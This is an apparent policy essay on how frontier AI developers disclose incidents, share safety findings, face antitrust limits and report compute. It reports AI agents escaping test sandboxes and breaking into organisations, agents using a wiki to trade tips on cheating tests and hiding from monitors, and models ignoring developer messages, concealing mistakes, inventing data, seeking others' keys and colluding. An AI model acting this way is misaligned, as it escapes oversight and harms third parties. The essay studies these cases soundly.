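In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets more exact deadlines. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The limit for the most severe incidents is two days, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The safety part of the code has applied since August 2025. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

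OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered that breach but may not cover future ones. OpenAI therefore probably had to report the breach in Europe, though state law may well have left reporting to its discretion.

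Two other incidents at OpenAI showed how much the duty to report depends on the meaning of "serious". In May the company's agents targeted RubyGems, the library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesman, OpenAI had filed no formal report about the incident. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggested that the company was interpreting its duty narrowly.

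Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki. On 7 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Nolan took this to be a report about the wiki. Eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesman may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, in which case both accounts could be true. Outsiders cannot check because the Commission does not publish the reports.

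### What developers disclosed next

Anthropic began to search its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found all three of its incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations its models had broken into. It published its findings on 30 July.

In the most serious incident described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic said the two victims it managed to contact had not noticed anything. It praised OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. It also listed how its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. For example, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, whereas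 Anthropic's had used an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake. The comparison was useful to other developers, and it also presented Anthropic in a better light than OpenAI.

An outside evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, found the next group of incidents. On 3 August it told OpenAI that models had exceeded the permitted limits in a routine cybersecurity test. OpenAI later disclosed that two of the 19 incidents involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 involved models from another developer, which it did not name. Because the institute tests models from several companies, it could see a pattern that each company would have seen only in part.

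The German wiki case became public very differently. For about two months, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned programming site, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nightingale, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had found out. Reuters published the story on 4 September, reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on anyone.

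OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was a case of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "similar to the ones we'd shared". This is a weak reason for withholding a report, since a second case of the same failure is evidence to other developers that the first was not a one-off. OpenAI also argued, more convincingly, that the industry had no agreed standard for disclosing such behaviour. The Next Web noted that the wiki fits none of the EU code's categories cleanly, because it involved neither an obvious security breach nor measurable harm.

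On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, together with six reports. Any employee can now flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally involve other companies, have no fixed deadline. If the reviewers reject a case, the employee who flagged it can take it to senior managers.

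The six reports cover behaviour that was mostly less dramatic than a break-in:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own notes telling itself to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
- Models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model went looking for other people's access keys, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
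- On two occasions models uploaded material to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises exchanged answers through an internal OpenAI system.
- A group of agents put a workbook on a public site, although their instructions were to use only local files.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes these as behaviours observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the earliest one. The new deadlines for publishing would not have shortened that delay, because they have no effect until an employee has spotted a case.

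The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on. The wiki incident involved an outside party, so OpenAI might have put it on the track with no time limit. OpenAI also says that legal and security obligations can delay publication. Even so, outsiders can hold the company to the specific commitments in the framework.

### Whether candid firms pay for their candour

Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that firms that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Later events partly support this prediction. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and The Next Web reported that 15 states had demanded that evidence be preserved. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary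 of that story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

But these officials were responding to break-ins as well as to disclosures. The Hugging Face breach was already public when OpenAI made its disclosure, so OpenAI might have faced an investigation anyway. A fair test of the effect of disclosure would compare two firms that had similar incidents, only one of which disclosed them.

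Anthropic and Google are the closest comparison. Models from each company had broken into three organisations during tests that involved Irregular. Anthropic published within a week of finding out, whereas Google took about seven weeks. Euronews described requests to OpenAI and Anthropic but none to Google. That fits the prediction, but there are other explanations. Google said that its model had done no harm, while one of Anthropic's had reached real data. Google also confirmed its incidents much later, so regulators may have had less time to act.

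OpenAI's record suggests that silence about an incident can also hurt a developer once somebody discovers it. The Hugging Face disclosure raised questions about how the agents had escaped, while the wiki story raised questions about what OpenAI had hidden and revived doubts about how thoroughly it had let outsiders investigate the earlier breach. Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, two members of Congress, had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer, and he promised hearings if the Democrats won the House.

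A dispute from February shows that openness can expose firms to accusations even when there has been no incident. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, used OpenAI's published safety framework to accuse the company of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). A vaguer framework would have given the group less basis for its accusation. However, OpenAI's disclosures also helped its defence, because it could point to a safety report that had explained its interpretation when the model came out.

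A firm's incentive to disclose an incident depends on how the penalty for disclosure compares with the expected penalty for silence. Suppose a firm loses 10 by disclosing an incident and 20 if it is caught hiding it. The firm still does better by staying silent if the chance of getting caught is below one half. Agents that write thousands of posts on a public website will probably attract attention, so OpenAI may have misjudged even its own narrow interest in the wiki case. When a training failure leaves no trace outside the firm, the firm does better by staying silent unless reporting brings some benefit of its own.

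### Whether disclosure spread or outsiders forced it

OpenAI's disclosure in July may have encouraged other firms to follow, as conditional cooperation would predict. They may instead have published what they expected outsiders to find, and the record contains examples of both.

| Disclosure | What outsiders already knew | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, 21 July | The victim had published but did not know whose model it was | Internal alert after the victim's announcement |
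| Anthropic on its three break-ins, 30 July | The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI on the British test, after 3 August | The evaluator had found the events | Message from the evaluator |
| OpenAI on the German wiki, 5 September | Researchers and Reuters had published | Reuters story |
| Google on its three break-ins, September | The *Wall Street Journal* had approached Google | Newspaper's enquiry |
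| OpenAI's six reports, 16 September | Apparently little | Unclear, but they came 12 days after the wiki story |

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence that one developer's candour can encourage another's. The company says it began looking for incidents because of OpenAI, and no outsider appears to have been close to discovering them. That changed within days, when Anthropic told Irregular and the victims on 27 July. Several outside organisations then knew about the incidents, and any of them might have made them public. Anthropic's decision to search therefore looks more voluntary than its decision to publish.

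Google learned of its incidents soon after OpenAI's disclosure but published nothing until it came under outside pressure. One firm's disclosure may therefore lead its rivals to check their own systems, which makes everyone safer, without leading them to share what they find.

The six reports in September are harder to classify. OpenAI promised the framework the day after the Reuters story, so outside discovery probably affected the timing. It explains the contents less well, because outsiders might have found the uploads to public websites but had almost no chance of seeing what a model wrote in its own notes or invented during training. OpenAI may have wanted to repair its reputation, influence future rules, help other researchers, or all three.

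Better evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. The most useful evidence would be the date each firm's staff first learned of an incident and the dates the firm told the victims, the authorities and the public. If firms publish soon after discovery whether or not outsiders are asking questions, fear of exposure is probably not the main reason they report. Comparing incidents that leave traces in other people's systems with incidents that do not would also help. If firms report mainly because they fear exposure, they should report many of the traceable incidents and few of the others.

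A year with less press attention would provide another test. Firms that report because they fear exposure should cut back, while those that report because their rivals do should continue for as long as the rivals do. The events of July are also hard to interpret because the developers shared a supplier, Irregular, and a problem there could expose several of them at once. A disclosure by a developer that had never used Irregular would be stronger evidence that one firm's openness had influenced another's.

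Little of what the public learned about AI incidents in 2026 was disclosed because the law required it. GovAI found that people had heard about the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

### The AI Incident Database and its missing contributors

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, hoping to give AI the kind of shared record of failures that aviation has. Members of the public submit reports of incidents, mostly news articles, and editors check them and group those that describe the same event. This method needs no cooperation from developers, but the press usually has to cover an incident before it can be added to the database.

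A record based on press coverage can miss important facts, as the OECD's separate monitor shows. Its entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward. The AI-written summary describes the damage and Hugging Face's response, but does not identify the developer or explain why the agent attacked. Anthropic needed both facts before it could know to check its own tests.

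McGregor had expected companies and governments to build databases and link them to his. After eight years this has not happened as he hoped, and he says the effort is probably at an impasse. Companies understand their own failures best but also have the most to lose from recording them. Many keep records of bugs and user complaints, from which they learn some of the same lessons without using the word "harm". Governments could collect the data instead, but McGregor expects powerful companies to resist any collection that might increase their liability.

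He advises companies to gather incident data internally and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without adding to their legal exposure. This would make each company's own products safer but do much less for other developers, which would never see the data, so it would help companies cope with the impasse more than it would resolve it.

A smaller collection shows how little companies share directly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 24 incidents from public sources and only two that companies shared anonymously during an assessment in February and March 2026. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from documents that Anthropic had published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference reflects how much each company had written about its models' misbehaviour at least as much as how the models behaved. Customers or legislators who read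 such counts as a safety ranking would penalise the companies that disclose the most.

### Counting the official reports

Official counts of incident reports could in principle show whether developers contribute through the legal channels. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. State legislators and the governor can see them, but companies may first remove what they regard as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary of incidents reported by developers and the public. Reports under the EU code go to the AI Office and national authorities. Journalists asked the Commission and learned which of OpenAI's incidents had been reported to it.

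California's first summary may be hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also said that when the state passed the law, no leading developer had met its thresholds for an incident report. A count of zero would therefore be consistent with either full compliance or no compliance. To distinguish between them, the state would need to know how many qualifying incidents had occurred, and it currently depends largely on developers for that information.

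## Sharing safety research and threat information between rivals

California will at least publish a summary of the incident reports it receives. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information privately, and outsiders learn about the exchange mainly from what the Forum chooses to publish, which so far has been very little.

### From the Forum's mandate to its agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined later. The six members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, 20 months after the launch, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

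For about a year before that, the Forum had worked with the members' experts and lawyers on what the firms could share and how to protect the firms legally. It also held trial briefings, in which it helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected. The briefings tested the channel, but because the material was already public, they did not test whether members would give up secrets.

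The agreement covers three categories of information, and sharing exposes a member to a different degree in each.

| Category | Examples | What a member reveals by sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training material) | A weakness in its own model, which rivals' models may share |
| Threats | Suspected attackers and their methods | Little, except that somebody attacked it |
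| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons, hacking, a model's ability to act on its own | How far its research has progressed |

These categories can include a member's own failures. When an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company, it exposes a flaw in the developer's safeguards and a worrying degree of autonomy. Google could therefore have reported its three break-ins to the other members as soon as it learned of them, but it did not have to, because sharing under the agreement is voluntary.

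### What outsiders can check

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds and used it to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned to say more about these resources later in the year.

An outsider can check who belongs to the Forum and what kinds of information the agreement covers. But the progress report gives no total for the items shared, names no contributors and includes no example of a flaw that a member fixed after a warning. It also mentions no penalty for a member that shares nothing. Readers therefore can't tell from the report whether all six firms sent warnings or one firm sent them all.

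The agreement itself isn't public. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found "very few public details" about how the sharing works. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three publications on the subject dated between March 2025 and May 2026: the announcement, the progress report and the issue brief on incident reporting.

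Keeping the contents of warnings secret is reasonable, but withholding the totals is harder to justify. A yearly count of warnings in each category would be of almost no use to an attacker, though a low count might embarrass members.

Some large developers are outside the exchange. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is not a member, and neither are any startups or smaller companies, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI are not members either. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a member's warning could also protect users of these firms' models if the firms received it. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, which might include SpaceXAI but are unlikely to include Moonshot, because the members regard some Chinese developers as a threat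 to warn one another about.

### Why firms share information on model copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation becomes adversarial when an outsider collects the outputs without permission, for example through accounts opened under false pretences. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

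A firm gives up little by sharing this information, which describes an attacker's misconduct and so doesn't embarrass the firm much or invite a lawsuit. Sharing may also help the firm directly, because the evidence of a copying campaign is spread across several companies, each of which sees only the accounts that targeted it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies pool details such as the accounts' network origins and patterns of behaviour.

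Each firm also has a reason to want its rivals' defences to work. If several developers have models of similar ability, a copier may need access to only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of six developers notices a copying campaign and can block it 95% of the time. The other five can each block it 80% of the time, or 95% if the first firm warns them. The chance that all six block it is 31% without a warning and 74% with one. If a successful copy would cost the first firm 10 in lost business, the warning saves it about 4.2 on average. A report cost 3 in the six-firm example, so the firm gains by warning the others even if they never warn it in return.

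This incentive is weaker for a firm whose model is far ahead, because a copy of a rival's inferior model would hurt it less. The incentive is also largely commercial. Copying has safety consequences, since a copier can release an open-weight model without the original's safeguards, but the firms would have reason to resist it even if it had none. The distillation exchange is therefore weak evidence that the members would share information that mainly benefits the public.

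Even this exchange seems to have been limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to Congress that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not discussed countermeasures. The companies were sharing information about detection but had not agreed on a response, which probably explains why Bloomberg described a joint effort while Just Security wrote that American companies were not working together to stop the copying.

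Evidence of a firm's own failures is much harder to share. If a developer discovers that its model hides mistakes from testers, sharing the finding has the same drawbacks as reporting an incident, and rivals get most of the benefit. Nobody else is likely to notice if the developer withholds the finding, whereas another member may discover that a copying campaign went unreported if it notices the same accounts.

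### Why a laboratory might withhold safety research

Information on threats and flaws goes out of date quickly. Research can stay useful for years, which makes it more valuable both to share and to keep private.

A developer might find a training method that makes its models much less likely to deceive users. It would have reasons to keep the method secret, or at least to delay publishing it until rivals are close to finding it themselves. Secrecy would let it sell a more reliable product than its rivals, and if regulators later required that level of honesty, the rivals would need time to catch up. Publishing the method might also mean admitting how often the current model deceives people.

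The commercial advantage of keeping a safety method secret depends on whether customers care about the risk it reduces. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't invent figures, but it has much less reason to pay for one that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because it faces that danger whichever supplier it chooses. Developers therefore have a stronger commercial reason to withhold methods that improve everyday reliability than methods that prevent only rare disasters. But many methods do both, so a firm protecting its advantage in reliability may also withhold methods that would help prevent disasters.

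Labs also have innocent reasons for not publishing, and these may account for most of what stays private. Writing a paper takes researchers weeks they could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too small to justify the time. Publishing some findings would also help people misuse models.

Safety research also overlaps with work on making models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, began partly as a way to make models do what people want. It also helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. A developer that hesitates to publish such a method could be protecting its profits, trying not to speed up a dangerous race, or both.

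An outsider could partly separate these motives by looking at who receives the unpublished work. Fear of misuse is a good reason to keep a finding from the public, but not from other developers that can store it safely. The Forum plans to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to release publicly. Overlap with capability research explains why a firm would also keep a finding from its rivals, but not from a government safety institute. A firm short of time might not write a polished paper, but it could probably still write a two-page note. A firm that shares with none of these audiences is more likely to be protecting an advantage or avoiding embarrassment.

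Firms can also gain by sharing. Publication attracts researchers who want credit for their work, and outsiders may correct or improve the work for free. A firm whose methods become standard has to change less when regulators adopt them. If an accident at a rival would lead to new restrictions for everybody, the firm also benefits when the rival uses its safety methods. Secrecy has limited value because another laboratory may make the same discovery. Developers are therefore unlikely to withhold all their safety work, and they do publish a good deal. But these benefits probably do more to encourage the publication of favourable results than of evidence that a firm's own model is unsafe.

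### Publication limits, crash data and joint tests

In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules by introducing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than others.

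One person said DeepMind had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it routinely published them after giving the affected firm time to fix the problem. The rules covered commercially important research in general, so the article doesn't show how much safety work DeepMind held back. In the same month, DeepMind published a report of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of advanced AI. The company could thus share its general thinking on safety while becoming more careful about results that compared its products with others.

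At OpenAI, lack of effort may have limited the sharing of safety research as much as secrecy did. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025), Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left, wrote that many people there worked on safety but that most of their work was unpublished, and that the company should do more to get it out. He did not accuse OpenAI of hiding the work for advantage. This is one person's impression, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much of the research was unpublished.

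Sandhaus and colleagues asked more directly about motives in another industry. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), they interviewed 12 employees of self-driving car companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. The companies rarely share these records, although pooling them could make every company's cars safer.

The interviews revealed two obstacles to sharing that earlier research had missed. First, the datasets take a lot of work to prepare and contain much of what a company knows about making its cars safe, so sharing them was politically difficult even between teams in the same firm. Second, the interviewees tended to see safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage rather than as public knowledge.

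The 12 interviews are the best direct evidence that employees see safety knowledge as a competitive asset, but they are too few to show how common the attitude is. The employees also described their reasons and may not have made the companies' decisions. Self-driving companies have a stronger motive than AI developers to keep such knowledge to themselves, because avoiding crashes is a large part of what they sell and regulators may keep their cars off the road until they can show that the cars are safe. AI developers can sell a chatbot with serious unsolved safety problems. The finding about internal politics may apply more directly to AI developers, since a team that has spent months building a set of dangerous test prompts may not want to share it even with colleagues.

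Competitors do share some research. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of whether models invent facts. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests.

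That arrangement avoided several of the usual problems. The companies contributed at about the same time, so neither had to trust the other to reciprocate months later, and each could see what it was getting. They also didn't have to give up many secrets, because the tests covered only models already on sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggested that fear of regulators might explain this limit, but commercial caution could explain it equally well. A second opinion would be most useful on an unreleased model, because its developer can still change it before the public is exposed to it.

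*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), also written by researchers from competing laboratories, warned that developers could lose the ability to read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and asked them to take care to preserve it. Researchers can readily agree on such a warning because it doesn't single out any company's product. The paper also gave developers a shared reason to take accidental grading of models' reasoning seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since admitted to grading it by accident.

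The evidence on publication from 2026 concerns failures more than methods. OpenAI's account of its grading error and its six misalignment reports in September show that a developer will sometimes publish findings that outsiders would probably never have made. But publication remains uneven across developers, since most of the public incidents in METR's collection came from Anthropic's documents. Counting papers would not show how much each firm withholds, because outsiders don't know how many findings it could have published.

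Private cooperation may be growing. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. The three also plan a joint standards authority, which Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares to the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. By then, however, the companies' lawyers had reason to worry about how a court might view such meetings.

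### How antitrust law can deter sharing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

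Safety is a weak defence under either approach, because courts look specifically for benefits to competition. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that it could forbid its members to bid against each other because competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might likewise refuse to excuse AI developers that agreed to limit competition, even if the agreement made the public safer. Developers that only exchange technical details of a flaw may not need a safety defence, since each remains free to compete as before.

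| Kind of exchange | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Technical details of attacks and flaws | Usually lawful if the firms keep to what they need for security |
| Joint tests and research | Rule of reason |
| Common safety standards | Usually rule of reason, with more risk if they shut out competitors |
| Prices and confidential product plans | Risky, because the exchange may itself be unlawful |
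| An agreement to exclude a rival | May count as a boycott, which can be illegal per se |
| An agreement to pause development or delay a release | May count as a limit on output, which can be illegal per se |

The details of an arrangement can move it from one row to another. A warning that a model can help design a weapon is technical information, but it may also reveal that the developer is about to release a much better product. Punishments for free riding can carry legal risk too. In the six-firm example, the most believable punishment was to temporarily exclude a member that shared nothing, but a company cut off from its competitors' security warnings might sue them for organising a boycott.

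Singh, writing in ProMarket, raised a similar concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix security flaws in important software. Google could use the model to secure its browser before smaller competitors had the chance. Singh also noted that the Justice Department regards an exchange of information as a possible violation even if it doesn't lead to an explicit agreement on prices.

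Companies may avoid even exchanges that a court would find lawful. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. Its lawyers have reason to be cautious, because they would share the blame for a lawsuit but probably not for an accident at a rival that a warning might have prevented. Legal review also takes time, and a researcher who finds a flaw that affects a competitor's model may decide that explaining it to lawyers is not worth the trouble.

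A firm that doesn't want to reveal its model's failures may also use antitrust law as an excuse, because blaming the law is more comfortable than admitting it fears the publicity. Just Security called antitrust fears a central factor but acknowledged that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too. Much of its evidence comes from the companies' own statements and off-the-record remarks by their staff. Meserole's testimony is more persuasive because copying hurts all the members, so they would have little reason to avoid discussing countermeasures if they weren't worried about the law.

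### What the US agencies have said

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had published in 2000. In February 2026 the agencies began a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines and asked, among other things, whether companies needed guidance on sharing information and data, according to the FTC. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark".

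Several organisations used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI, including RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026). The Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, wanted the new guidelines to contain clear safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity.

Officials have since sent mixed signals. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) described agencies as still intent on prosecuting exchanges of competitively sensitive information, but newly interested in explaining what was allowed. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. That month Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but also to make sure companies weren't breaking the rules on information-sharing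 and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

In July the Justice Department revived its business review letters, which tell a company whether the department would be likely to challenge a specific plan (Morrison Foerster, *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division’s Business Review Letters*, 2026). A letter can take months, which is too slow for a warning about a jailbreak but fast enough for approving the rules of a permanent exchange. Singh pointed out that the department moved faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together on protective equipment.

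In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for rival AI companies to be allowed to coordinate on slowing development. FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep out new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

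That month, another senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the administration was calling the companies' request an attempt to dig a moat around their businesses.

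Most of this criticism targeted a coordinated slowdown, so companies can learn little from it about whether their researchers may send a competitor the details of a jailbreak. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in November.

### A safe harbour and the fear of collusion

A safe harbour would protect companies from antitrust claims when they share safety information in good faith. Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said antitrust should not block legitimate sharing of information on cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law. Felstead thinks the 2015 law might already cover some AI safety research, but that companies would need clearer wording to rely on it.

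Agency guidance alone would not be enough, because it doesn't bind state authorities or private plaintiffs. In September 2026 a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The case concerns an alleged slowdown, not an exchange of safety findings, but a cautious lawyer could worry that records of meetings between competitors would be used as evidence in a later suit.

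According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Two senators and two members of the House, from both parties, then introduced a bill in July that would offer wider protection. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let companies share information and help each other with six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation by China and three other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, and substantial loss of the ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. Companies could also coordinate delays in developing or releasing models.

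The July bill has several safeguards against abuse. A company that wanted its protection would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. It would need internal controls on other uses of the information it received, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to increase the risk. A Just Security article argues from these safeguards that companies could hardly abuse the protection, but it is not impartial, because its writers work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

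Critics fear that companies would use safety talks to protect their profits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Firms that meet to discuss dangerous capabilities can easily learn when their rivals plan to release new models. They could then agree that anything beyond their own products is too dangerous to sell, or adopt a safety standard that only large companies can afford to meet. One expert told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that other industries have a long history of presenting anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

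The Chamber asked a group of antitrust experts whether companies that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance, such as business review letters, would help. One warned that if enforcers accepted safety as a justification for less competition, companies would soon ask them to accept other social goals too. Miller likewise argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow developers to do more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

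Much of the disagreement is about coordinated delays. People who fear a race value them more than any other form of cooperation, but they are also the easiest form to abuse. A safe harbour limited to technical information about attacks, flaws and failed safeguards would carry much less risk, because every firm would remain free to set its own prices and release dates. Members of an exchange could still agree to keep incidents from regulators. Such an agreement would fail the bill's good-faith test, but the test could be applied only if an outsider discovered the agreement. Giving an official access to the exchange's records would reduce that danger, though members might then share less.

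Even with immunity from antitrust claims, members would also still have their other reasons not to share information. Immunity would probably help most with sharing countermeasures against distillation, which members already want to discuss, and least with sharing evidence of their own models' failures.

The companies can test how much antitrust law limits their sharing without waiting for Congress to act. The Forum could ask the Justice Department to review a written plan for exchanging technical findings, including those about members' own models. If the department approved the plan and members still shared little, they could no longer plausibly blame the law.

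## Disclosing how much compute is used

Developers that publish safety papers and privately exchange jailbreaks still disclose very little about how much compute they use. The main obstacle is that rivals can use the figure, while most of the benefit of disclosing it goes to governments and the public. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits explain little of the reluctance, since the figure is easy to compile and publishing it doesn't involve admitting fault.

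### What the figures measure

The best-known measure of compute use is the number of operations in a model's main training run. A developer can also disclose which chips it used and for how long, or how it divides its total compute among training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers. The main training run may be a small part of that total, because developers try many ideas before they settle on one.

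Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it processes. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹³ tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP by this formula. OpenAI's own figure was 3.14 × 10²³. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those.

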